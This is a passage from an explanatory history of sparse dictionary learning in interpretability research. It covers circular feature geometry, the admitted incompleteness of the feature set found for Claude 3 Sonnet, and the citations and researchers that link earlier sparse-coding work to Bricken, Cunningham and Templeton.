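A third possibility is that some features aren't single directions. Activations might lie on a circle, for example, with each position meaning something slightly different. If a code may use only one element at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to 38% of a vector's length, sixteen up to 20%, and thirty-two up to 10%. Every larger dictionary yields new features on the circle, and no size is correct. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such curved structures could be one reason features keep splitting.

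Templeton and colleagues doubt that they have found anywhere near all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they don't know how they would tell if they had. They think a complete set for all layers would take much more computing power than training the model did, unless someone finds more efficient methods.

### Citations and people

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues cited the studies of word vectors by Arora, Faruqui, Subramanian, Zhang and their colleagues, and Cunningham and colleagues described their approach as similar to that of Yun and colleagues. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues wrote that many of the earlier papers anticipated the idea of superposition in different terms, and they traced the modern idea partly to Arora and colleagues. That credit is a little generous, since Arora and colleagues' claim about word senses did not require superposition in the 2022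 sense.

Several people also connect the two periods. Bruno Olshausen co-wrote the 1996 paper on images and the papers on word factors and transformer factors, and Bricken and colleagues thank him for comments on their paper. According to *Trenton Bricken*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, Bricken wrote a doctoral thesis on sparse representations in biological and artificial neural networks and was a visiting researcher at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, where Olshausen works. Hoagy Cunningham, who led one of the 2023 studies, co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

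Adly Templeton is first author on *Scaling Monosemanticity* and was a core contributor to *Towards Monosemanticity*. The same name appears on *Word Equations*, written at Williams College in 2020, and is rare enough that this is almost certainly the same person. *Word Equations* described 30,000 words with a dictionary of 3,000 elements, which took a few hours to compute on 32 processors. Four years later, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had more than 30 million elements.
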